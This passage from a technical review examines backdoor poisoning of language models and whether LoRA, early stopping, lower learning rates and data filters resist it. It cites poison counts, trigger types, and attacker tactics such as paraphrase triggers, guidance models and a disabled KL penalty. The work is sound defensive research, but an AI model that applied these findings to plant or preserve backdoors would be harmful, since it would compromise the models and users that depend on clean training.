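In the last row, the trigger is the wording of the prompt that accompanies the review. LoRA lowered the ASR for every trigger and had slightly higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning each time. The syntactic trigger kept the highest ASR despite having the fewest poisoned samples, but some of its apparent successes may be ordinary misclassifications of the paraphrases.

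The protection varied between models. With the rare word as the trigger, the ASR after LoRA fine-tuning was about 32% on Vicuna and Mistral, which each have 7 billion parameters. On LLaMA, it was 64.58% in one set of results and 9.46% in another with the same trigger and dataset, so small differences in the setup may matter a lot.

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect with the information bottleneck, a theory in which a network keeps only the information needed to predict the label. They argue that a model that can change few of its parameters ignores the trigger because it is irrelevant to the task. Strictly speaking, the trigger is redundant rather than irrelevant, because every training review that contains it has the target label, but the rest of the review already predicts that label.

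Because of this redundancy, the order of learning has a more lasting effect than it does with wrong labels. Once the model has learned sentiment, it already classifies the clean-label poisoned reviews correctly, so their gradients shrink and it learns little more from the trigger. With flipped labels, the gradients stay large until the model learns the trigger. Zhao and colleagues' test with flipped labels is consistent with this explanation. On SST-2 with LoRA, the attack success rate was 60.84%, about four times the rate for the rare-word trigger with correct labels.

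LoRA's protection also depended on its rank. Training 3.68% of the parameters (a rank of about 256) instead of 0.12% raised the rare word's ASR from 15.51% to 74.92%. Liang and colleagues report that higher ranks, in a range from 4 to 512, also weakened BERT-large's resistance to backdoors with flipped labels. A higher rank helped only against untargeted poisoning, so for resisting backdoors they recommend the lowest rank that still performs well enough. The learning rate may again be part of the explanation, since Zhao and colleagues list a rate of 2×10⁻⁵, which is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA.

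Adding more poisoned samples only partly offset the defense. With 1,500 samples, the rare word's ASR under LoRA was 54.57%, whereas full fine-tuning reached 74.26% with just 50. Matching that rate under LoRA would therefore take more than 30 times as many poisoned samples. If the two classes are about equal in size, 1,500 poisoned samples would also put the same strange word in over 40% of the reviews with the target label, which even a person skimming the data would notice.

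Zhao and colleagues then showed that guidance from a smaller, fully fine-tuned model restored the attack, raising the rare-word trigger's ASR on OPT from 15.51% to 94.94%. The attacker must run the training, so this threatens anyone who outsources training and counts on LoRA for safety, but not someone who downloads only a dataset and trains the model themselves. When the larger model's own training data was clean, the ASR stayed at about 2%, so keeping the poison out of that data would still have worked.

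### Raising the attacker's price

Limited fitting can be useful even if an attacker could overcome it, because doing so raises the risk of discovery. How much the risk rises depends on the attack. Against clean-label poisoning with a rare-word trigger, LoRA forced the attacker to poison a large and obvious part of the data. But in Lelle's experiments, halving the rank increased the number of poisoned samples the attacker needed by only about a third.

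Forcing the attacker to use more poison also helps less if the dataset is large. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. If so, even several times as much poison could be a tiny fraction of a large dataset, and a victim who inspects a random selection would probably miss it.

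An attacker can use a stronger trigger instead of more poison, but a fixed sentence that is easy to learn is also easy to find, since the same words appear in hundreds of samples. In tests on BERT by Wu and colleagues, the word-based filter BKI reduced the sentence trigger's attack success rate from 99.89% to 33.05%, but left the syntactic trigger at 94.85% and the style trigger at 82.46%. Triggers that paraphrase the text, as these two do, are a greater problem because they partly resist limited fitting and word-based filters mostly miss them.

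Filters that compare whole samples do better. In the same tests, the clustering filter by Cui and colleagues left ASRs of 45.61% for the syntactic trigger and 22.43% for the style trigger. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more accurate method, GraCeFul. It computes the gradient that each training sample produces in the model's output layer, then uses a cosine transform to extract the gradient's broad pattern. It sorts the samples into two clusters by these patterns and discards the smaller cluster.

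On question-answering datasets with a poisoning ratio of 10%, GraCeFul found nearly all the poisoned samples and reduced the average ASR to 0%. It relies on poisoned samples being a minority, which would stop being true only as they approached half of the dataset, so an attacker who adds samples to overcome limited fitting gains little against this filter. But the method always discards a cluster, even when the data is clean. That cluster could include a small category of unusual but legitimate samples, which limited fitting already makes harder to learn.

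### Combining limited fitting with a filter

No published experiment seems to have tested a data filter combined with limited fitting. Zhu and colleagues ran each filter separately from their own methods of limiting fitting. Wu, Cheng and colleagues likewise treat filtering and MuScleLoRA as alternatives. MuScleLoRA combines low-rank adaptation with trusted samples but leaves the poisoned samples in the data.

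Zhu and colleagues' results for different poisoning ratios can be used to estimate roughly how much filtering the data first would help. Suppose an attacker poisons 20% of SST-2 with the syntactic trigger, and a filter removes half of the poisoned samples and no clean ones. The 692 remaining poisoned samples would make up 11.1% of the data, and at that ratio the width-1 network would have an ASR of about 45% instead of 65.90%. This estimate assumes that the filter misses poisoned samples at random. A real filter would tend to catch the crudest paraphrases, and the ones it missed might be more effective than average or less.

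Cui and colleagues' filter relies on a first training run in which the model comes to represent poisoned samples differently from clean ones. In Zhu and colleagues' feature maps, this difference appeared only after the model had learned the trigger, so limiting the fit in the first run could hide the poison from the filter. The victim would do better to train the first model without limits, remove the suspicious samples, and limit the fit only in the second run, which the filter requires anyway.

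A restrained model might also work as a detector of poisoned samples. If it has learned sentiment but not the trigger, its prediction on a poisoned review will differ from the flipped label, so the victim could discard the samples with the highest loss. This can't work against clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct, and it would also remove difficult clean samples.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) found that a loss filter also fails against an attack that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. With 1% of 10,000 training samples poisoned, discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned samples, no better than chance. The paper suggests that the model had already learned to refuse during safety training, so the poisoned answers did not have unusually high loss. Limited fitting could have the same weakness, because it relies on the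 model being slow to learn the behavior the attacker wants.

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains a deliberately limited model to capture the trigger and combines its predictions with those of the main model. Because the limited model already accounts for the poisoned labels, training pushes the main model less strongly to learn the trigger too. The method relies on a low-capacity model learning the trigger first, whereas moderate fitting relies on it learning the task first. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that either can happen, depending on which layers the model uses. A victim who filters by loss without knowing which case applies might discard the clean samples and keep the poison.

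Filters that measure how natural a text looks can miss poisoned samples. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the poisoned samples repeated the original instruction, which made them on average more predictable to a language model than the clean ones. Discarding the least predictable samples was therefore ineffective.

Tests against an attacker who knows about the defense are also missing. Zhao and colleagues come closest, since they designed an attack for models trained with PEFT, but their attacker controls the training. Liang and colleagues explicitly exclude the design of better attacks from their study. The attacks in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments all came from earlier papers and were not designed to overcome limited fitting. An attacker who expected the defense could test poisoned datasets on a model trained with similar limits before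 publishing one, so the reported ASRs may underestimate what such an attacker could achieve.

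## Whether the results carry over to instruction tuning

Most of the experiments so far use models that choose among a few labels. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants rely on instruction tuning, which trains a generative model on pairs of instructions and responses. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers get these pairs by merging existing datasets, having another model write them, or collecting them by hand, and human-written and open-source data are especially exposed to poisoning.

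Free text gives the attacker more options than a label does. A poisoned response can answer the question correctly and then add a link to a malicious site, so the trigger doesn't have to outweigh the evidence for the correct answer. Free text also makes it harder to choose how much to limit fitting. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studies open-ended question answering, which has no ground-truth labels, so the victim has no simple measure of clean accuracy to guide that choice.

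Instruction-tuning datasets mix many tasks, which weakens the argument that models learn common patterns before rare ones. If a dataset contains 756 equally common tasks, each makes up 0.13% of the data. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data then supplies more examples of the trigger than there are of any single task. However, the tasks have much in common, and the model can learn them together.

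Many runs are also already short. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists one epoch of rank-8 LoRA at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ as its default training. A victim can shorten such a run only by stopping partway through the data.

### Poison that spreads across tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues were the first to directly test limited fitting in instruction tuning, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, following the recipe of Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model. The attacker wants the model to treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive, whatever the task.

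The training data came from ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 samples each, and the team put poisoned samples into five of them. Training lasted ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The team measured the attack by inserting the phrase into negative texts from thirteen datasets not used in training.

The team chose the poisoned texts with a score:

score = normalized count of the trigger − normalized probability that the text is positive

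A high score means that the text repeats the phrase and that a language model classifies it as negative. In a simple linear classifier, such a text with the label "positive" produces the largest gradient on the trigger's weight. Repeating the phrase works like a larger trigger feature in the two-feature example, so it also makes the model learn the trigger faster.

With 100 flipped-label samples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the triggered texts, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Clean-label samples were less effective, with the model misclassifying 55.6% of triggered texts after 100 samples and 77.6% after 400.

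Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at every kind of task. They used 756 training tasks and replaced some responses with the trigger phrase. On new tasks, the poisoned model often answered triggered inputs with a single character or nothing. The attack worked better when the poison was spread over more tasks. With 756 poisoned samples in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number of samples spread over 36 tasks, it lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

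### Early stopping on Tk-Instruct

During training on the "James Bond" data, validation accuracy rose much faster than the attack's success, and most of the change in the backdoor came between the third and sixth epochs. This is the order that Zhu and colleagues found in RoBERTa. The team tested two restraints on the 3-billion-parameter model, along with a filter that removes samples with a high loss:

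| Defense | Triggered texts misclassified (%) | Drop in validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten epochs at 10⁻⁵) | 92.8 | – |
| Stopping after two epochs | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| Ten epochs at 10⁻⁶ | 29.9 | 8.0 |
| Removing 6.3% of the data, then retraining | 35.2 | 3.0 |

Stopping early was the better restraint on both counts. Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate allow half as much total movement as two epochs at the full rate, yet the slower run had the stronger backdoor, as in Zhu and colleagues' results for the sentence trigger. The gap of 8.5 points may be partly chance, since Wan and colleagues saw some variation between training runs.

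The paper calls the protection from early stopping moderate. It tests early stopping only against the attack on sentiment and toxicity, where the model still answers with a label, and not against the attack that ruins free-form responses.

The filter's results separately support the two-stage account, because loss distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones well only when the model had learned the tasks but not yet the trigger. The team trained a model for two epochs, ranked all the training samples by loss, and removed those with the highest loss until half of the poison was gone. This required removing 6.3% of the data. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, the figure was 22.4%, because the loss was high on everything. It rose to 53.2% with a model trained for six epochs, which had by then learned the poison too.

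### Tens of poisoned samples in one epoch

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested shorter training on a larger model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. When a harmful request ends with three Latin-sounding words, the backdoor makes the model comply instead of refusing.

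The dataset mixed harmless instructions with harmful requests. Each poisoned sample contained a harmful request, the trigger and a compliant answer. An equal number of samples showed the model refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so that it would learn to comply with such requests only when the trigger was present. The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran each setting five times.

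A hundred times as much clean data hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR), while the number of poisoned samples largely determined it. The team fitted an equation to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k is the poison count:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Solving it for an ASR of 50% gives these values:

| Samples in the dataset | Poisoned samples needed | Poisoning ratio |
|---|---|---|
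| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit about as well, so the exact values matter less than how little the count changes.

One epoch was evidently enough for the model to learn the backdoor, although Wan and colleagues' model had learned little of its backdoor after two. The learning rate explains part of the difference. The weights can move as far in one epoch at 5×10⁻⁵ as in five epochs at 10⁻⁵, which is within the period when Wan and colleagues saw their backdoor emerge. The models and attacks differ too much for a closer comparison, but a victim can't assume that training for one epoch limits fitting without considering the learning rate.

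The team found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which it fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. In one experiment, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned samples in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so the reason could be LoRA, the learning rate, the size of the model or something else.

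### Poison count and poisoning ratio

Most earlier studies describe the amount of poison as a ratio, and Zhu and colleagues found that raising this ratio strengthened the syntactic backdoor. They always used the same 6,920 reviews, so the number of poisoned reviews rose with the ratio, and their results can't separate the effects of the two.

A short calculation shows when each one matters. Suppose a dataset of n samples contains k poisoned ones, and the victim trains for E epochs with batches of B samples and a learning rate η. With plain gradient descent, each poisoned sample moves the weights by η/B times its gradient, g, every time it appears. If g stays about the same, the poison pushes the weights by a total of

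total push = η × E × k × g / B

The size of the dataset does not appear. In one epoch at a fixed learning rate, 20 poisoned samples push the weights equally far whether the other samples number 1,000 or 100,000. The run takes E × n / B steps, which can be written as T, and the poisoning ratio is p = k/n. Substituting both gives the same quantity in another form:

total push = η × T × p × g

The threat depends on the number of poisoned examples if the victim trains for a fixed number of epochs, and on the fraction of the data that is poisoned if the victim trains for a fixed number of steps.

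Pretraining experiments fit the first form of the equation. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data with 0.1% to 5% poison. Runs with different poison ratios had about the same attack success rate after training on the same number of poisoned samples.

The calculation leaves out how the poison is distributed over batches. When a tenth to a half of a batch was poison, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor the more densely they were packed. The team suggests that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Adam could produce this effect because it limits how far one step can move a weight. Ten poisoned samples in one batch would then achieve less than ten in separate batches. In a realistic attack, few batches would contain more than one poisoned sample.

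The calculation also assumes that clean samples don't undo what the model learns from the poison. They were unlikely to in the Llama experiments, because the data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The refusals bear most directly on the backdoor, and their number always equaled the number of poisoned samples. A dataset with thousands of refusals might require more poison, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it would.

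The equation suggests that the victim could weaken the backdoor by training on less of the data. If an attacker has placed 100 poisoned samples in a dataset of 100,000, the fitted equation gives an ASR of about 86% after a full epoch. A random tenth of the dataset would contain about 10 poisoned samples, which gives an ASR of about 11%. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the victim would also lose nine tenths of the clean data. The defense would fail against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the sources, because a dataset ten times as large would then contain ten times as many poisoned samples.

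### Learning rates, schedules and later clean data

Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for both Llama and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On Llama, with 10,000 samples, the attack needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates but reached a high attack success rate (ASR) at a range of rates. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they used 1,000 samples and changed a multiplier that scales OpenAI's own learning rate. Lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90.

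The attacker needed 4.5 times as many poisoned samples when the learning rate fell 16-fold. If only the combined size of the poisoned updates mattered, the attacker would have needed 16 times as many, or 320. One possible reason for the gap is that a backdoor requires some minimum number of separate updates even when each is large, so most of the extra update size at the highest rate has no effect. Whatever the cause, slowing training this much protects the victim less than the equation predicts.

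The experiments provide little evidence about how much the defense would interfere with the victim's own goals for fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions, and the team did not measure progress on any task the harmless data might have taught it. Fine-tuning without poison lowered its accuracy on 100 easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of an option. In a case like this, a lower learning rate might even preserve abilities. A victim teaching the model something new would face a harder choice, because a lower learning rate could also limit how well the model learns it.

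When Llama's learning rate fell steadily from 5×10⁻⁵ to zero, as it does in many training programs, poison scattered evenly through the data worked about as well as before. Poison concentrated at the end of the run worked much less well, because the training steps had become tiny. A victim who trusts some sources less than others could put data from those sources last, but the model would then learn little from it.

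At a constant rate, 100 or more poisoned samples placed at the end of training were very effective, but 20 were not. The same 20 had more effect at the beginning, which surprised the team. Fewer samples were enough at the end if the harmless training before them was shorter. The harmless training therefore seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, though the team has no good explanation for this.

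Training on clean data after the poisoned samples weakens the backdoor. When all the poisoned samples came first, the ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples. The effect is slow, which may be why it doesn't protect a model trained on shuffled data. If 20 poisoned samples are scattered among 100,000, only about 5,000 clean samples separate each from the next, and the last one comes close to the end of training.

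Examples that target the bad behavior lower the ASR much faster. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30% in versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the German backdoor. The victim doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to guess what the backdoor makes the model do.

### LoRA and stronger restraints on generated text

The theory by Liang and colleagues predicts that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, and they checked this on a generative model too. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and poisoned 2% of it so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. The attacks come from earlier work:

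| Attack | ASR, full fine-tuning (%) | ASR, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91 | 84.85 |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93 | 88.89 |
| VPI | 86.87 | 84.85 |

LoRA had the lower ASR each time, by 2 to 6 points. Liang and colleagues consider this consistent with their results on classifiers, but LoRA gives hardly any protection here, since the attack still succeeds more than five times out of six. All six figures are multiples of 1/99, so the test probably had 99 prompts and the gaps amount to six, four and two of them. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The table also gives no rate for an unpoisoned model, which might comply with some of the requests anyway.

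There was probably too much poisoned data for LoRA to have much chance of preventing the backdoor. Alpaca has about 52,000 samples, so 2% of the full dataset is roughly 1,040, while only about 20 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fairer test would use a few dozen, near the point where the attack begins to work.

A much stricter restraint did stop backdoors in generated text, at a high price. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested it before presenting their own filter, GraCeFul. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, with a tenth of the data poisoned. A triggered question received its correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. The table gives the accuracy averaged over three attacks and the ASR of each attack, in percent:

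| Defense | Average accuracy | ASR, word trigger | ASR, sentence trigger | ASR, two-part trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.97 | 99.30 | 98.45 | 95.35 |
| MuScleLoRA | 39.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeCE | 60.65 | 95.15 | 21.55 | 95.60 |
| Clustering filter | 59.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MuScleLoRA, which combines LoRA with trusted samples, removed the backdoor completely. An ASR of zero is unambiguous here because no clean model would add that invitation by accident. But accuracy fell by about 24 points, whereas the same method lowered Llama2's accuracy on film reviews by less than 2 points. Wu, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the restraint is too strict for this kind of task. A pretrained model can learn to judge sentiment from about a hundred trusted reviews, but a hundred questions may not be enough to teach it to give factual answers in exactly the expected form.

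DeCE, a gentler restraint designed for generative models, changes only the loss function. It preserved accuracy, but it only partly stopped the sentence trigger and didn't stop the others. The clustering filter by Cui and colleagues was the best of these options. It left no backdoor and reduced accuracy by about 3 points.

Ordinary LoRA is also unreliable against clean-label poison. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports an ASR of 87.62% for FLAN-T5-small, a small instruction-tuned model, after rank-8 LoRA training on a classification dataset. Only 5% of the data contained the trigger "mb", always with correct labels. Zhao and colleagues had found an ASR of 15.51% for a rare-word trigger under rank-8 LoRA on OPT, with more poison. The experiments differ in model, data and settings, so rank alone is a poor predictor of how strongly a model will learn a backdoor.

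The evidence from masked diffusion models, the newest kind of language model, is no better. These models fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting and removing backdoors in them, but does not test weaker training as a defense. On three of the paper's models, rank-8 LoRA with 1% poison still produced average ASRs of 96% to 99%. The paper also uses full fine-tuning to plant other backdoors, but only to check that its detector works on those too. The attacker runs the training in these attacks, so the results don't show what a victim could achieve by training more cautiously.

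### Larger models

Zhu and colleagues' defense depends on the model having too little capacity to learn the trigger, so larger models should be harder to protect. The attack on "James Bond" supports this. With 100 flipped-label samples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter one. The rate rose little further at 11 billion parameters because it was already close to 100%. With correct labels, the rate was 24.8% for the 770-million-parameter model and 55.6% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

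Wan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer training steps to reach the same misclassification rate, so a stopping point that was safe for a small model may be too late for a large one. Stopping earlier would not necessarily make the defense worse, since a larger model probably learns the ordinary tasks sooner as well.

The attack that ruins every kind of response shows the opposite trend, lowering scores by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 points in the largest. Larger models are therefore not always easier to poison. They may be better at giving sensible answers even after a few hundred samples train them to produce nonsense.

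Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more clean data for larger models, as developers usually do. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger produce gibberish, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If clean data dilutes the poison at all, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document. Lelle's results from fine-tuning two sizes of Qwen suggest the same.

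### Agents, preferences and reinforcement learning

The closest recent test on a current model is *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which varies the learning rate for Qwen3-8B. The model is an agent that carries out tasks with tools, and half of its training examples are poisoned. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the agent did not reliably learn the backdoor at low learning rates, and it became bad at its ordinary tasks at high ones. No single rate produced a reliable and specific backdoor in a useful agent for every combination tested.

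A low rate can interfere with a backdoor even at a ratio of 50%, which is encouraging for limited fitting. But the experiment looks for the best rate for planting backdoors, not for a rate at which a victim would still get what they wanted from the training. Qwen3-8B can already use tools, so an agent that has learned almost nothing from fine-tuning may still look useful.

Another kind of poisoning, subliminal learning, gets stronger when fitting is limited. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's answers even though the answers seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests an attack of this kind on Alpaca. LoRA models were more vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones at every rank, even when the team chose each learning rate by the loss on held-out data. Penalizing large weights, a standard way to limit fitting, made a rank-256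 model as vulnerable as the low-rank ones.

The trait needs no trigger, so this isn't a backdoor, but the theory of moderate fitting would predict this result. Moderate fitting favors common patterns, and the signal resembles a common pattern more than an exception because it is spread thinly over a large part of the data. Mixing in clean answers weakened the attack at every capacity, whereas clean data had hardly any effect on Llama's trigger.

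After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Souly and colleagues cite several successful backdoor attacks on this stage. Some target the model that learns to predict the preferences, and others target direct preference optimization, which doesn't use such a model. They note that these studies did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fewer steps or a lower learning rate would stop such an attack, either.

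Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, is nearly as unexplored. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attacker trains coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters, first with two epochs of rank-16 LoRA and then with reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. On unfamiliar code, success varied widely between projects when 25% of the data was poisoned and was more consistent at 50%.

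In reinforcement learning, the natural counterpart to limited fitting would be the KL penalty, which lowers a model's score for drifting from its earlier behavior. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* turned this penalty off. A victim who runs the training could turn it on, but it would help only if the model had no backdoor when reinforcement learning began.

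## When the pretrained model is already poisoned

In weight poisoning, the victim's fine-tuning data are clean, but the downloaded model already contains a backdoor. Clean data don't include the trigger, so no training example corrects the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only when training on ordinary examples happens to change weights it relies on. Low learning rates, short runs and training only a small part of the model all make those weights change less, so more of the backdoor survives.

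### What clean fine-tuning removes

*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, by Zhao, Gan and colleagues, measured this on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B. In the main tests, the attacker knows the victim's task but doesn't have the victim's data, so the team planted each backdoor with a substitute dataset, such as IMDB for SST-2. It added the rare word "mn" to samples that already had the target label, which gave attack success rates (ASRs) above 95%, and then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data. The ASRs after fine-tuning are below, in percent. CR consists of product reviews, and CoLA of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

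| Model | SST-2: full fine-tuning | SST-2: LoRA | CR: full fine-tuning | CR: LoRA | CoLA: full fine-tuning | CoLA: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63 | 99.70 | 43.17 | 92.58 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| RoBERTa | 13.75 | 99.74 | 46.08 | 99.93 | 99.86 | 100.00 |
| LLaMA | 33.66 | 100.00 | 99.58 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On SST-2, LoRA left the backdoor almost entirely intact in all three models, while full fine-tuning removed most of it from RoBERTa and much of it from LLaMA. Poor learning of the task can't explain the difference, because the LoRA models learned sentiment about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones, or better in LLaMA's case. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned, LoRA usually had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning.

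Full fine-tuning failed on CoLA in every model, with ASRs of 98% to 100% for both the word trigger and a fixed sentence. The backdoor may not account for all of this. The attacker's target was label 0, which means "ungrammatical" in the standard version of CoLA, and inserting "mn" into a sentence makes it ungrammatical. A clean model might also predict label 0, but the study reports no ASR for clean models.

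Full fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoor reliably in other tests. In Vicuna-7B, the word trigger still had an ASR of 98.57% on SST-2 after full fine-tuning. In LLaMA, the sentence trigger had an ASR of 99.67% after full fine-tuning when the attacker had planted it using the victim's own dataset, compared with 14.19% when the attacker had used IMDB. In one case, the syntactic trigger on CoLA, BERT had a lower ASR after LoRA (16.45%) than after full fine-tuning (23.99%).

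Zhao, Gan and colleagues also compared two versions of P-tuning, a PEFT method that trains a few prompt vectors. RoBERTa's average ASR on SST-2 was 90.43% with the first version and 58.83% with the second, which trains more parameters. Of the training settings they varied, only the learning rate seemed to have much effect on how well the backdoor survived.

### Weak updates and low rank

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails to remove the backdoor because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, not because its low rank leaves too little capacity to overwrite it.

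They measure strength by singular values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest one is the most it can stretch any vector. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far smaller than that of the pretrained weights across layers.

To work out how strong an update has to be, Luong and Chen consider a single linear layer that gives each label a score. LoRA changes its weights from W to W + sBA, where s is the scaling factor α/r, and every input vector has length 1. The correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input if s is greater than

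s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here, σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update BA. The backdoor's strength, ρ_bd, is how strongly the pretrained weights push a triggered input toward the attacker's label, as a fraction of the strongest possible push for weights with that σ_pre. The term ρ_eff equals ρ_cl − ρ_tr, where ρ_cl is how strongly the update pushes a clean input toward its correct label and ρ_tr is how much of that push the trigger can undo. Both are fractions of the update's strongest possible push. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

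For example, let σ_pre be 20, σ_Δ 0.5, ρ_bd 0.6, ρ_cl 0.5 and ρ_tr 0.1. Then ρ_eff is 0.4, and the threshold is

s* = (0.6 / 0.4) × (20 / 0.5) = 60

With the paper's BERT settings of α = 16 and r = 8, s is only 2. The pretrained weights push toward the attacker's label with a force of 0.6 × 20 = 12, while the update is guaranteed to push back with a force of only 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The update would have to be 30 times larger to match the backdoor. A better-aimed update would need a smaller increase, since doubling ρ_eff halves the threshold.

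The paper's assumption makes ρ_bd a lower limit on the backdoor's push, but the proof mistakenly uses it as an upper limit. A backdoor whose push exceeds ρ_bd could therefore survive above s*. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its highest possible value, is always safe and raises the threshold in the example to 100.

Rank doesn't appear in the formula. With two labels, a rank-1 update to this layer could change the balance between them in any way, because only the difference between the two scores matters. A deep network is more complicated, so experiments are better evidence. When Luong and Chen increased the scaling factor of a finished LoRA update in LLaMA without changing its rank, the ASR at first stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. But at a factor of 128, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell too.

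Their explanation for why the updates point in unhelpful directions is less convincing. They note that the poisoned models could often do the victim's task before fine-tuning, so LoRA had little left to learn. That fits BERT, which already had an accuracy of 86% on CR, but not LLaMA, whose accuracy on SST-2 was 51%, about the same as guessing. LoRA raised that to about 96%, and the backdoor still worked every time.

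### Strengthening LoRA's updates

The remedy that Luong and Chen propose, RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), has three parts. The first is dropout on the pretrained weights, which randomly switches off about 10% of them during training. The update then has to learn more of the task itself, which should raise ρ_cl. The second part is a penalty for overlap with the pretrained weights, meant to lower ρ_tr:

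penalty = λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

The columns of U and V are singular directions of the pretrained matrix, and λ, usually 10, sets the weight of the penalty. U and V should contain only the leading directions, because with a complete set the penalty would measure only the size of A and B.

The third part of RoRA comes after training. For each matrix in the model's top three layers, it sets the scaling factor to σ_pre/σ_Δ, so that the update's largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

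With the word trigger on SST-2, RoRA lowered the ASR to 7.48% in BERT, 6.49% in RoBERTa and 2.31% in LLaMA. BERT and RoBERTa were slightly more accurate than with LoRA, while LLaMA was about 2 points less accurate. On CoLA, BERT's ASR fell to 4.85% with no loss of accuracy compared with full fine-tuning, so the trigger word "mn" can lose most of its effect on a model that still judges grammar accurately. The sentence trigger on CoLA was much harder to remove, with ASRs of 60.06% in BERT and 74.90% in RoBERTa.

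The comparison favors RoRA somewhat. Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for their own method but take the LoRA and full fine-tuning figures from the earlier study. Still, a choice among runs is unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to below 8%. They also tested two of the parts separately on SST-2 (ASR in percent):

| Training | RoBERTa, word | RoBERTa, sentence | LLaMA, word | LLaMA, sentence |
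|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.74 | 87.09 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Dropout only | 10.34 | 65.68 | 22.99 | 12.76 |
| Overlap penalty only | 13.42 | 93.84 | 77.45 | 98.35 |
| All three parts | 6.49 | 17.05 | 2.31 | 11.88 |

Dropout contributes more than the penalty in every column, but it needs the right rate. Switching off 5% of LLaMA's pretrained weights left an ASR of 54.13%, while switching off 30% cut accuracy to 88.63% and sharply raised the ASR again. A victim would notice the loss of accuracy at 30% but could not tell that 5% is too low. Raising α before training does not replace rescaling afterward. RoBERTa's ASR with RoRA was 69.2% at α = 128.

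### Using the surviving backdoor as a detector

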